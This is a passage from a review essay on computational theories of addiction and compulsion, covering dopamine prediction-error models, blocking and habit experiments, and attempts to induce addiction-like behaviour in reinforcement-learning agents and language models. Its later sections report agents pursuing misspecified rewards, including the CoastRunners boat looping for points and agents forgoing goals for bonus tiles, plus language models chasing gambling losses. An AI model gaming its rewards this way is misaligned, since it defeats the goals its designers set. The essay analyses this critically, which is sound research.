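| Trial | Error when the bell rings | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Much later, with no juice | 1 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is unexpected, and the value of the bell rises from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial the bell itself produces a positive prediction error, and the juice is only half a point better than expected. Over further trials the error at the juice shrinks to zero and learning stops, but the bell still produces an error because the animal never knows when it will ring.

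Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that the neurons fired in a burst when a reward came as a surprise. Once a cue predicted the reward, they fired at the cue instead, and they paused if the reward did not come. Redish (2021) recounts in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that Read Montague and colleagues recognised this pattern as the error signal of an existing method for training robots. Schultz, Dayan and Montague combined the recordings and the theory in a widely cited 1997 paper. Researchers have since found similar signals in rodents and in people, although Liebenow and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the human signals follow the method's formula rather than a simpler comparison between reward and expectation.

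The error does not measure pleasure. In Redish's example, someone who puts the right money into a drinks machine and gets the expected drink still enjoys it, but has nothing to learn about the machine.

The theory explains punishment less well, which matters when compulsion means persisting despite harm. Dopamine neurons fire only about four times a second at rest. A missing reward already silences them, so it is unclear how they could signal that an injury is worse. Liebenow and colleagues describe one possible solution, in which the brain learns separate values for good and bad outcomes and combines them when it makes a choice. If an action always brings a reward of 1 and a shock of −1, a single value would settle at 0, as if the action had no consequences. Separate values would record both the reward and the shock. A person could then learn correctly how harmful something is and still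 give the harm too little weight when choosing.

### A drug whose error never reaches zero

In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built a model of what happens when a drug interferes with this signal. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user got more than expected. Redish represented the extra dopamine by a quantity D, which learning cannot cancel. Leaving out some details of timing, the error becomes

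δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

The error is therefore always at least D. The next table compares food with a drug when each delivers a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and D is 0.2.

| Trial | Food: error | Food: value afterwards | Drug: error | Drug: value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
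| 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 2.66 |

Every dose adds at least 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the drug's value. By the 18th dose, the value exceeds the 1 point the drug actually delivers, and it keeps rising as long as the user takes the drug. If an alternative is worth 2 points, the drug's value exceeds it at the 68th dose.

Without the minimum in the formula, D would simply be added to the ordinary error, and the drug's value would settle at 1.2, as though the drug were a slightly larger reward. The minimum also distinguishes the model from reward misspecification. The boat in CoastRunners collected points on every lap, so its high estimate of a lap's worth could be accurate, whereas the drug user's estimate is higher than anything the drug delivers.

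In Redish's simulations D was much smaller, only 0.025 against an ordinary reward of 1. The simulated users started taking the drug because it was rewarding, and the small surplus gradually came to drive their choices. Raising the cost by 0.1 reduced choices of the drug by about 8%, compared with about 15% for a natural reward. A good enough alternative could still compete with the drug, which Redish suggests is why paying people in vouchers to stay off drugs works to some extent. The model predicts that vouchers will work best early on, before the drug's value has risen far.

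The model also predicts that an experienced user's dopamine will surge twice, at the cue and at the drug. With food, the second surge disappears as the animal learns. Experiments have found both surges in rats taking cocaine. However, Redish later noted that they occur in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, and the formula does not predict that division. According to *Disordered gambling*, a review of gambling as an addiction, tests in people have given less clear results.

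Redish thought the brain's adaptation to repeated doses would keep the value from growing without limit. In a second version of the model, each dose made dopamine 1% less effective. With the figures in the table, the minimum addition would start at 0.02 and shrink by 1% with each dose, so these minimum additions could never total more than 2. The simulated users behaved much as before.

Relapse is harder to explain, because if the drug stopped arriving, ordinary learning would cut its value by a tenth at each failed attempt. A value of 2.66 would fall below 1 after ten attempts. Redish acknowledged that such models poorly describe how learned behaviour fades, and especially how it returns after seeming to have gone. One difficulty is that dopamine neurons respond much less strongly to a missing reward than to an unexpected one.

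### The blocking objection

Blocking provides a sharper test. An animal first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light and a tone together, followed by the same food. Because the light already predicts the food, the error is zero and the animal learns little about the tone.

A drug should not produce blocking if Redish is right. The error would still be at least 0.2 when the tone appeared, so the tone's value would rise by about 0.02 with each pairing and reach 0.4 after twenty. In 2007, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in rats and found that blocking did occur.

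A second experiment also went against the model. As Redish describes it, Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers that delivered the same dose of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model predicts that even a small dose should add to a lever's value, but the results did not fit.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argue that cocaine was a poor choice for the test. Cocaine keeps released dopamine in place for longer but tends to reduce the firing of dopamine neurons, and the error signal is thought to lie in brief bursts of firing, which nicotine increases. This is a reasonable reply about the biology, but Redish had used cocaine as the main example and explicitly predicted that it would not show blocking.

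Jaffe and colleagues repeated the test with nicotine and food in 134 rats. For some rats, a first cue already predicted the reward when the second cue was introduced, which should have blocked learning about the second. For the others, the first cue had predicted nothing. Later, the rats could press either of two levers, one of which turned on the second cue. A rat indifferent to the cue would press that lever half the time.

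| Reward | Presses for the second cue, after a predictive first cue | Presses for the second cue, after an unpredictive first cue |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 59% | 69% |
| Nicotine | 57% | 55% |

Blocking appeared with food but not with nicotine. However, the nicotine rats showed little preference for the second cue even when nothing should have blocked learning about it (55%, not reliably above half). With so little learning to block, the experiment cannot show that nicotine learning escaped blocking. The difference between the food and nicotine patterns was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

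Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven nicotine rats that had worked hardest for the first cue. These rats pressed for the first cue 91% of the time and for the second 74% of the time, which was not a significant drop. Eight comparable food rats dropped significantly, from 92% to 66%. With only seven nicotine rats, the test could easily have missed a real drop. The comparison was also no longer between rats whose first cue was predictive and rats whose first cue was not.

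Redish cites this result to support a different reply to the blocking objection, which is that the model describes only the minority of animals prone to addiction. Redish says that most of the rats showed normal blocking with nicotine and only the high responders did not. The published figures do not show normal blocking in the nicotine group as a whole, and the evidence for the exception comes from those seven rats. There are other good reasons to study a vulnerable minority, since some rats choose cocaine over sweet water or cross an electrified floor to get the drug. But as of 2021, nobody had established whether those rats also fail to show blocking.

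*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* offers a rival dopamine model that allows for blocking with drug rewards. The model divides decisions into levels, from abstract choices such as seeking a drug down to particular movements. Early in drug use, the abstract level controls behavior and learns quickly from punishment. After long use, the lower levels develop a strong preference for the drug, and punishment has less influence. This matches experiments in which rats became insensitive to harmful consequences only after prolonged drug use.

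It argues that earlier models wrongly make immediate punishment ineffective from the beginning. The formula in Redish's paper does have this effect. If the first dose brings a penalty of 5 points along with its reward of 1, the ordinary error is −4, but the formula's minimum replaces it with +0.2, so the user learns to value the drug slightly more. This seems a more serious problem than blocking, because the model was meant to explain how people come to ignore harm, but its users ignore harm from the start.

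Despite these difficulties, *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* describes a persistently positive prediction error as a leading hypothesis for why drug cues trigger craving. It assumes that dopamine neurons' response to the cues approaches a maximum, as Redish also thought likely.

### How much do rats value cocaine?

When experienced rats can choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, most take the sweet water. This conflicts with the idea that repeated doses keep raising cocaine's value, which predicts that these rats should prefer cocaine to most other things. Experiments that measure effort do seem to support that prediction. In one common design, the first dose requires one lever press, the second two, the third four, and so on, until the rat gives up. The same rats usually work harder for cocaine than for the sweet water.

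Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems, which value cocaine differently. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* gives a simpler explanation. Cocaine is a stimulant, so a rat that has just had several doses may press more because it is more active. To test this, the researchers repeated the effort test in 23 more rats with a ten-minute wait after each reward, long enough for the stimulation to wear off. The rats' willingness to work for cocaine fell to about the same level as their willingness to work for sweet water, which did not change.

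Vigorous repetition is therefore not a reliable measure of value, because the drug may simply make an animal do more of whatever it is doing. A minority of rats choose cocaine, and the runaway-value account could still be correct for them. But a theory of cocaine's effect on every user has to explain why most rats prefer the water.

### Wanting without liking

People with addictions often say that they no longer enjoy the drug but still want it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's theory of incentive salience explains this by distinguishing "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the pull that the reward and its cues exert on behaviour. Dopamine produces wanting, so repeated drug use can make the cues more compelling without making the drug any more pleasant.

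Berridge and Robinson tested the distinction by watching rats' faces, since rats have recognisable expressions of pleasure and disgust. Changing dopamine altered how strongly a reward drove the rats' behaviour but not their expressions, whereas changing opioid receptor activity did alter the expressions. Earlier work with people had also suggested the distinction. When patients could stimulate their own brains electrically, the sites they stimulated most were not always the ones they found most pleasant.

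The theory overlaps with Redish's. Redish compares wanting to the learned value of a situation the agent can reach, and a drug need not become more enjoyable in either theory. The theories differ on how far a drug's effects should spread. In Redish's model, only situations that lead to the drug gain extra value. If drugs instead make the brain more responsive to reward cues in general, cues for other rewards should become more compelling too.

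*Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* supports the wider effect. Rats first learned that a cue signalled a reward, and 11 of them then received repeated doses of cocaine. After a period without the drug, these rats pressed a lever more when the cue appeared, while the 13 untreated rats did not. The cue had never signalled cocaine, so the extra pressing did not come from the cue predicting the drug. The groups were small, and the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.05).

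Incentive salience is a possible mechanism for compulsion in the stricter sense of acting against one's own judgement. A cue can make someone want a cigarette even when they judge that it would be unpleasant and harmful. But wanting something strongly does not make it impossible to refuse. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, accept that people have little direct control over their dopamine system, but argue that they can still control how it affects what they do. They compare this to perception, where a person cannot choose how an optical illusion looks but can choose not to act on it.

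### Habits that need no reward

The theories above explain persistence by what an animal values or wants. According to habit theories, an animal may instead repeat an action without considering the result. In Redish's example, a rat that plans presses a lever because it brings cheese and cheese is good, while a rat acting from habit has learned only that pressing the lever is good. Researchers can use outcome devaluation to distinguish planning from habit.

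Even this kind of habit involves value, because the rat has learned that pressing is good. In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) proposed that habits need no values at all. In their model, an action becomes habitual because the animal has often performed it. Each action has a habit strength H in each situation, which changes according to

H ← H + α(a − H)

where a is 1 if the animal performed the action and 0 if it did not. No reward appears anywhere in the formula. With α at 0.1, an action performed 20 times in a row has a habit strength of 0.88, whether it brought food, nothing or a shock. A separate, goal-directed system still considers rewards, and the two compete to control behaviour. Reward usually gets an action started, and repetition then entrenches it.

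The difference is clearest when the reward stops. If the animal performs the action ten more times without reward, the action's learned value falls from 1 to 0.35, while the habit strength rises from 0.88 to 0.96. The habit keeps getting stronger as long as the animal repeats the action, even though every attempt fails.

Choice stickiness is the special case of this rule where α is 1. H is then 1 for the action just performed and 0 for the others. When α is lower, H reflects a longer history, so a single different choice does not erase the habit.

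The quantity in brackets, a − H, is an action prediction error, the gap between what the animal did and what it usually does there. It shrinks as the action becomes routine. In 2025, Greenstreet and colleagues reported evidence for such a signal in mice that had learned to go left or right depending on a sound. They found it in dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions. By manipulating this activity, they could strengthen the link between a sound and an action without any reward. The signal made associations more stable once ordinary reward learning had established them, but the mice could not learn from it alone which action earned the reward.

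Some dopamine signals may therefore reinforce repetition itself. However, Greenstreet and colleagues studied healthy mice doing a task correctly, so their results do not show that this signal causes compulsions. Such a signal would normally be useful, because an animal that has found the right response could repeat it without having to work it out again.

*Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation* (Lim, Cardinal and colleagues, 2019) examined habits in 70 people with cocaine addiction and 55 controls. Over 96 trials, participants learned which of two buttons earned points for each of six animal pictures. The researchers then told them to withhold some of these responses, which no longer earned points. They counted people who kept pressing anyway as more habitual.

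Lim and colleagues found that the cocaine users' slower learning from feedback did not fully explain their habitual responding. Users who had never properly learned what each response earned might have fallen back on habit, but being in the cocaine group still helped predict habitual responding, as did how strongly a person's learned values had guided their earlier choices. The result may not be specific to cocaine, since 48 of the 70 users were also dependent on opiates.

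Habit cannot explain all of addiction either. Redish gives the example of someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs, which is unlikely to be a well-practised routine. Such a person plans flexibly towards a goal they may wish they did not have.

### Stickiness in addiction, gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder

If one fault in the dopamine system produced both compulsion and perseveration, people with compulsive disorders should all be unusually prone to repeating their choices. Two studies have tested this by fitting learning models to choices between two stimuli in tasks where the better option changed occasionally.

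The models convert values and stickiness into a probability. For a choice between the stimulus a person chose last and the other one,

chance of repeating = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = β(V(last) − V(other)) + stickiness

Here β measures how strongly learned values guide the choice. Suppose β is 3 and the person has correctly learned that the last choice is now worth 0.3 and the other 0.6. With no stickiness, they repeat the last choice 29% of the time. With the same learned values, they repeat it 52% of the time if stickiness is 1 and 13% if it is −1.

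Kanen and colleagues' 2019 study tested 18 people addicted to stimulants, 19 people with OCD and 19 controls. The study found raised stickiness in the stimulant group and lowered stickiness in the OCD group. When the researchers simulated the task with the fitted models, the stimulant group made more perseverative errors than the controls, and the OCD group made fewer. These differences disappeared when the researchers gave every group the same stickiness towards stimuli. The stimulant users still needed more trials to learn each reversal, so they had a learning problem as well as raised stickiness.

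In *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal*, Zühlsdorff, Verdejo-Román and colleagues (2023) used similar methods with 20 people addicted to cocaine, 18 with gambling disorder and 18 controls. They had expected stickiness to be higher, especially in the cocaine group.

| Study | Group | People | Stickiness compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
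| Kanen and colleagues | Stimulant addiction | 18 | Higher |
| Kanen and colleagues | OCD | 19 | Lower |
| Zühlsdorff and colleagues | Cocaine addiction | 20 | No clear difference |
| Zühlsdorff and colleagues | Gambling disorder | 18 | Lower (weak evidence) |

The result for stimulant addiction did not clearly recur in cocaine users, even though ten of the 18 stimulant users in the earlier study were dependent on cocaine. The gambling result is also uncertain. Kanen and colleagues found differences at the conventional 95% level, meaning that the range containing 95% of the plausible values excluded zero. Zühlsdorff and colleagues found none at that level and relied on a 75% range. They made 15 comparisons, across three groups and five measures, and reported four differences. If a 75% range excluded zero by chance a quarter of the time, about four differences would appear even if the groups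 were identical. Their statistical method makes chance findings rarer than that, but the gambling result still needs to be replicated.

In contrast, a pooled analysis cited by Zühlsdorff and colleagues found that people with gambling disorder made more perseverative errors than controls on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The two findings are compatible. Stickiness measures repetition across all trials, while a perseverative error on the card test means continuing to follow a rule after it has changed, so someone could switch freely between two pictures and still keep following an old rule.

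The effects of dopamine drugs further complicate dopamine accounts of compulsion. Kanen and colleagues tested each person on a placebo, on a single dose of pramipexole, which activates a group of dopamine receptors, and on a single dose of amisulpride, which blocks the same group. Amisulpride reduced the stimulant users' tendency to repeat the same stimulus, but pramipexole did not. Both drugs reduced their tendency to choose the same side of the screen. Neither drug changed either tendency in the people with OCD.

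This pattern would not occur if more dopamine simply made people more likely to repeat their choices. The dose may partly explain it, because at low doses these drugs can act mainly on receptors that regulate dopamine release, which can reverse their usual effect. Even so, the results suggest that repeating a stimulus and repeating a location depend on dopamine in different ways.

Stickiness also did not correlate significantly with how severe people's compulsive symptoms were, or with how long the stimulant users had been taking drugs. But each analysis included only 17 or 18 people, so a correlation had to be nearly 0.5 to count as significant, and the study could have missed a moderate one.

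### Compulsion without perseveration

The people with OCD in Kanen and colleagues' study were less sticky than controls, so a general tendency to repeat actions cannot explain their compulsions. Something more specific must make a person recheck a door, such as doubt that it is locked or the relief of checking.

Gambling poses a different problem for dopamine theories. *Disordered gambling* objects that in Redish's original model only drugs can cause addiction, because only a drug can supply dopamine from outside. A slot machine supplies none, so the prediction error should shrink as the gambler learns how rarely the machine pays out.

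In 2007, Redish and colleagues proposed a separate explanation for gambling, which Redish's 2021 chapter summarises. In most learning models, the agent knows which situation it is in, but a gambler has to work this out and can do so in a biased way. In their model, a win raises the value of the current situation, while a loss leads the agent to conclude that it was in a different situation. Someone who wins on a machine on Friday and loses on Saturday might decide that the machine is good on Fridays. The loss then doesn't reduce the value of playing on a Friday. An early big win could keep such a person playing for a long time, even though the dopamine signal is working normally.

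By 2008, Redish and colleagues had concluded that addiction is a symptom with several possible causes, among them overvaluing the drug, forming habits too fast, giving too little weight to the future and holding false beliefs about what the drug will do. Later evidence fits this view better than it fits any single dopamine mechanism. A better alternative might help someone who overvalues a drug, but it would do less for someone acting from habit, who is not comparing the options. Two people who take the same drug equally often can therefore need different treatment.

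## Addiction-like and checking behaviour induced in artificial agents

Researchers have tried to reproduce addiction and compulsive checking in artificial agents. If the dopamine theories carry over to machines, an agent should learn to assign a "drug" a higher value than the reward it delivers, as the simulated users in Redish's model did. In the first two experiments described here, however, the drug was an extra reward, and pursuing it could be the best choice given the agent's rewards.

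### A drug in the game of Snake

*A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) proposed treating the failures of AI systems as psychological disorders, on the grounds that complex systems would become as hard to analyse as living minds. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, who wrote that paper, soon tried the idea out in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018). They trained agents to play Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid eating seeds. Each seed makes it one cell longer, and the game ends if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that paid k times as many points as a seed but made the snake u cells longer, which made the rest of the game harder.

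They called play addictive if the drug left the snake with worse prospects but was still worth more in total. Suppose a seed pays r points and leaves the snake with a future worth V, while the drug leaves it with only V/l, where l is greater than 1. The agent should take the drug if

kr + γV/l > r + γV

Future reward can't exceed the value of filling the whole board. On the 8 × 8 grid, with a snake that starts four cells long, that means at most 60 more seeds. The drug is therefore certain to have the higher value if (k − 1)/γ is greater than 60, which requires k to be above 55 when γ is 0.9. The drug is a poor use of space if k is smaller than u, the number of cells it adds to the snake. To meet both conditions, the drug would have to add more than 55 cells on a board with 60 free.

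Behzadan and colleagues compared games with a worthless drug, a weak drug (k = 1.5, u = 4) and a stronger drug (k = 6, u = 8). They state that the stronger drug met both conditions, but (k − 1)/γ was only about 5.6, too low to meet the first. Addictive play was still possible because that condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but their derivation did not predict it.

Agents scored best in the game with the worthless drug. In the other two games they ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. A snake that ate whichever item was nearer would also have eaten about as many drugs as seeds, since both appeared at random positions. The lower scores are also weak evidence of addiction, because every drug made the snake four or eight cells longer, which made the game harder. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have settled on a mediocre strategy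 that more exploration would have improved.

A deeper problem is that an agent that is "addicted" by their definition is playing correctly for the rewards it was given. The inequality already accounts for the harm the drug does to the snake's future, so whenever it holds, taking the drug earns the most discounted reward.

### One adjustable term for each disorder

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a much larger study, which imitated seven disorders and included 1,375 training runs. Prasad imitated each disorder by adjusting a single setting, usually an extra reward or penalty. In the addiction version, the agent received a small bonus for every step it spent on a "drug" tile in the corner opposite the goal. In the checking version, it received a bonus for returning to a checkpoint. Prasad chose the main measure of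 each disorder before running the experiments and trained at least ten agents at each level of that disorder's setting.

| | No bonus | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug bonus per step | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Share of time on the drug tile | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Checking bonus, before it shrinks | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

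Prasad describes both responses as graded, but only checking rose fairly smoothly. The drug had almost no effect at the two lower doses and then abruptly dominated behaviour. The estimate at the third dose was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.77.

Prasad's agents estimate value with the help of six "appraisals", such as how many threats are in view. The four controls were a standard agent, an agent with the appraisals but no disorder term, one with random numbers in place of the appraisals, and one with a curiosity bonus. Prasad reports that none of them reproduced a disorder. This is not quite true of checking, since the agents with a curiosity bonus checked at a rate of 0.14, close to the 0.16 at the second dose. They solved the checking task only 6% of the time, which Prasad attributes to exploring too far into the lava.

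The controls are good evidence that the added terms caused the behaviour, but they don't show that it resembles addiction. That would at least require testing whether an agent acts differently when the same bonus comes from something nobody would call a drug, and there is no reason to expect that it would.

### Two designs that failed to produce checking

Doubt can make a person check more. Prasad's first design penalised agents for uncertainty to induce checking, but they checked less. The penalty depended on how widely an agent spread its probability over its next actions, so an agent could avoid it by acting decisively, without checking anything.

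The second design gave agents the same bonus every time they returned to the checkpoint. Agents ignored a small bonus and finished the task, but when the bonus was large they kept returning and never finished, as with the reward-earning lap described earlier.

Prasad then halved the bonus after each return. With a starting bonus of 0.6, successive returns earn 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and so on, and the total stays below 1.2 however often the agent goes back. The best number of returns is now finite. If the agent loses 0.12 points per return by delaying the goal, it should make no returns at the lowest dose, one at the second, two at the third and three at the highest. The graded checking in the table is roughly optimal under this reward.

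The shrinking bonus is meant to represent reassurance that wears off. In the agent, this ends the checking, but a person with OCD may keep checking even as each check reassures them less, and the model doesn't explain why.

It is also odd that Prasad rejected a constant bonus as a model of checking but kept one as a model of addiction, since the two gave much the same result. The agents mostly ignored the bonus when it was below a certain size and gave up the goal to collect it when it was larger.

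### Which behaviours stopped when the term was removed

Prasad then continued training the most severely affected agents, with the disorder's term either kept or removed. Each result is an average over five agents.

| Imitated disorder | Measure | Term kept | Term removed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Time on the drug tile | 0.68 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Checking | Checking rate | 0.23 | 0.00 | Yes |
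| Mania | Death rate | 0.53 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Depression | Share of moves that go forward | 0.00 | 0.20 | Partial |
| Anxiety | Choice of the risky route | 0.00 | 0.20 | Little |
| Post-traumatic stress | Choice of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 | Little |
| Impulsivity | Choice of the larger, later reward | 0.11 | 0.00 | None |

An agent that spends its time on the drug tile finds out immediately that the bonus has gone, whereas an anxious agent keeps taking the safe route and never discovers that the risky one no longer carries a penalty. Offering a reward for reaching the feared route did not help, because the agent never went there to collect it. A temporary penalty on the safe route, which Prasad compares to exposure therapy, did work. Afterwards, the anxious agents chose the risky route 93% of the time and the post-traumatic ones chose the short route 90% of the time.

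Behaviour can therefore outlast the reward or penalty that produced it if the agent never tries the alternative. The "addicted" agents recovered completely, which is much less like the human disorder, in which relapse is common. Redish's model does not explain relapse well either, so the recovery does not by itself show which kind of fault the agents had.

### Why a constant bonus is not Redish's drug

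Prasad cites Redish's theory as the basis for the drug bonus, but the bonus works like any other reward. This is easiest to check in a three-dimensional version of the task, for which Prasad gives all the figures. Reaching the goal gave 1 point, and an episode lasted at most 250 steps. With a drug bonus of 0.1 per step, agents spent 63% of their time at the drug according to the main text, and 79% according to a table in the supplement. Over a full episode, that comes to 16 to 20 points before discounting, so going straight to the goal for 1 point would have been a mistake.

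Suppose an agent can stay on such a tile indefinitely and γ is 0.99. Its estimate of the tile's value will settle at 10, and the reward prediction error will then be

0.1 + 0.99 × 10 − 10 = 0

The estimate is accurate and learning stops. In Redish's model, by contrast, the error never reaches zero and the estimate keeps climbing.

Prasad created a reward that conflicted with the goal, and the agents learned to pursue the reward. Their "addiction" is therefore reward misspecification by construction, and so is the snakes', to the extent that they had one. To build an agent with the fault Redish described, an experimenter would have to keep the reward the same and change the rule the agent uses to learn from it.

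Two tests could distinguish an agent with a faulty learning rule of Redish's kind from one with an ordinary bonus. The first compares the value the agent has learned with the reward it actually collects, since only the faulty rule would let the learned value grow without limit. The second offers the agent a better goal. An agent with an ordinary bonus should switch once it has learned that the goal is worth more, however long it has been using the drug, whereas one with Redish's fault would need a more valuable goal the longer it had been using. Neither the Snake study nor Prasad's study reports either test.

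This difference affects how an agent can be repaired. Prasad's agents recovered when the bonus was removed, but if the learning rule is faulty, removing one drug would leave the agent just as vulnerable to the next.

### A planner that oscillates between two cells

A loop can also look compulsive when an agent has neither a tempting reward nor a fault in learning. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) gives the example of a robot that always steps to the neighbouring cell with the lowest "fear" value. Suppose it starts in cell A, which has a value of 0.1 and neighbours at 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The robot steps to the 0.3 cell, B. B's neighbours are A and two cells at 0.4, so the robot steps back to A. It will go back and forth forever, because the rule ignores both the goal and where the robot has just been.

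More capable planners can get stuck in similar ways. When two routes score almost the same, a tiny change in one estimate, or the order in which the software lists the options, can determine which route is chosen. A robot that makes a new plan at every step may then keep reversing. If it added up fixed penalties for each move all the way to the goal and kept to the plan with the lowest total, it would not oscillate, because returning to a cell it had already visited would add to the total.

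Howard's remedy is to forbid the robot from immediately undoing its last move, or to penalise it for doing so. In the example, the penalty would have to be more than 0.3, because otherwise the robot would still choose A over the cells at 0.4. To detect the loop, Howard keeps a short record of the robot's positions and flags any cycle of two or three cells that persists.

Howard calls this behaviour neurotic and compares it to that of a socially anxious person who alternates between staying at home and taking solitary walks. The pattern of choices is similar, but the robot's behaviour can be fixed simply by adding a rule against turning straight back. That rule would not help an agent that collects a bonus on a drug tile. A record showing A, B, A, B could come from this planner or from an agent rewarded for every return to A, so the record alone is not enough to choose a remedy.

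### Language models at the slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a simulated slot machine. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so every dollar bet lost 10 cents on average and the best strategy was not to play. In half the games the stake was fixed at $10, and in the rest the model could choose any amount from $5 to $100. The table shows how often each model went bankrupt.

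| Model | Fixed stake | Chosen stake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Some of this gap follows from the bet size. A player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and with fixed stakes the models stopped after two to nine rounds on average.

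Continuing to play was also not always clearly irrational. Lee and colleagues switched five additions to the prompt on and off in every combination, so only a quarter of the prompts gave both the chance of winning and the payout, which are needed to work out whether a bet is worthwhile. On some machines, continuing after a loss is the better choice. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a later experiment with GPT-4.1, includes a machine on which every loss raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, up to 80%, so a player who keeps going long enough comes out ahead.

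A further test dealt with both problems. Three of the models played with all five additions, so they knew the odds, and the maximum bet was the same whether or not they could choose their stake. They still went bankrupt less often when they had to bet the maximum every time than when they could bet any amount up to it, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum.

Lee and colleagues then varied how much control Llama had over its stake. It went bankrupt in 2% of games when they set the stake at $70, in 5% when it chose a stake at the start and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. They conclude that the danger lies in choosing a new stake after a loss. But Llama also played much longer when it could change its stake, about 16 rounds, while it usually stopped at its first loss when it could not. Playing longer on a machine that loses money on average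 also makes bankruptcy more likely.

There is more direct evidence that the models chased their losses. After a loss, models that could choose their stake raised the share of their balance they bet by 58% on average. With a fixed stake, this share rose by 10%, about what the smaller balance alone would cause, since $10 is 10% of $100 and 11.1% of $90.

In a second game, the models chose between three losing investments and a safe exit. Asking a model to set its own target increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Models raised their target during play in nearly half of these games, compared with 11% to 17% of games without the request. Telling them to maximise their reward made no clear difference to the bankruptcy rate in this game.

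Lee and colleagues call the pattern "addiction-like" because it matches clinical signs of problem gambling, such as chasing losses. They state that they are not claiming the models experience craving or withdrawal. The dopamine theories do not explain the pattern, because the models were not trained while they played, so no learned value could build up from one bet to the next.

Lee and colleagues also changed the internal activity of two of the models. They measured how a model's activity differed between rounds in which it had bet boldly and rounds in which it had bet cautiously. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it decided raised its bets, and removing it lowered them. They had used a different pattern to predict how aggressively the model would bet, but changing that pattern had no effect on the bets, so a signal that predicts a behaviour need not be part of its cause,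 as with the classifiers that detect repetition.

The results fit the broader sense of compulsion, persisting despite harm, better than the stricter one. An explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and chosen stakes in every model that had one. At least some of the losses therefore seem to reflect how the models interpreted the task, rather than an inability to act on a judgement that they should stop.

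### Do clinical words help?

The strongest argument against clinical labels for language models is that their behaviour may come from their training text, which includes many accounts of gamblers chasing their losses. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, argue that a model may reproduce such behaviour by extending familiar text, without sharing any process with the people described. Lee and colleagues told the model in their basic prompt that it was at a casino, and in half of their prompts they suggested that the machine might have hidden patterns. Schulz and Scheuber point out that apparent illusions of control were most prominent with those prompts.

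Lee and colleagues tested one kind of imitation by showing models an example game in which the player kept raising the stakes. Bankruptcy rose in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule, so they conclude that imitation explains little. But this tests whether models copy the prompt, and is weak evidence about habits absorbed from training text.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a different test, which is to show the prompt to models from other developers and ask them to predict the result. They tried it on a study in which GPT-4 scored as more anxious after reading about traumatic events and less so after a relaxation exercise. Three models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes in a human reader. GPT-4's scores therefore can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a plausible continuation of the text, though they don't rule out such a state. Nobody appears to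 have run this test on the slot-machine results. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them, and found none that had used a test to rule this explanation out for a model trained on text. (Two language models did the coding, and no human checked it.)

Similar choices can have different causes. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 language models on the St Petersburg game, a bet with an infinite expected payout that people will pay only a little to play. The models' caution resembled people's. But when the researchers limited the length of the game or let the models play repeatedly, many moved towards exact mathematical limits, and changing the player's wealth or occupation often had weak or inconsistent effects.

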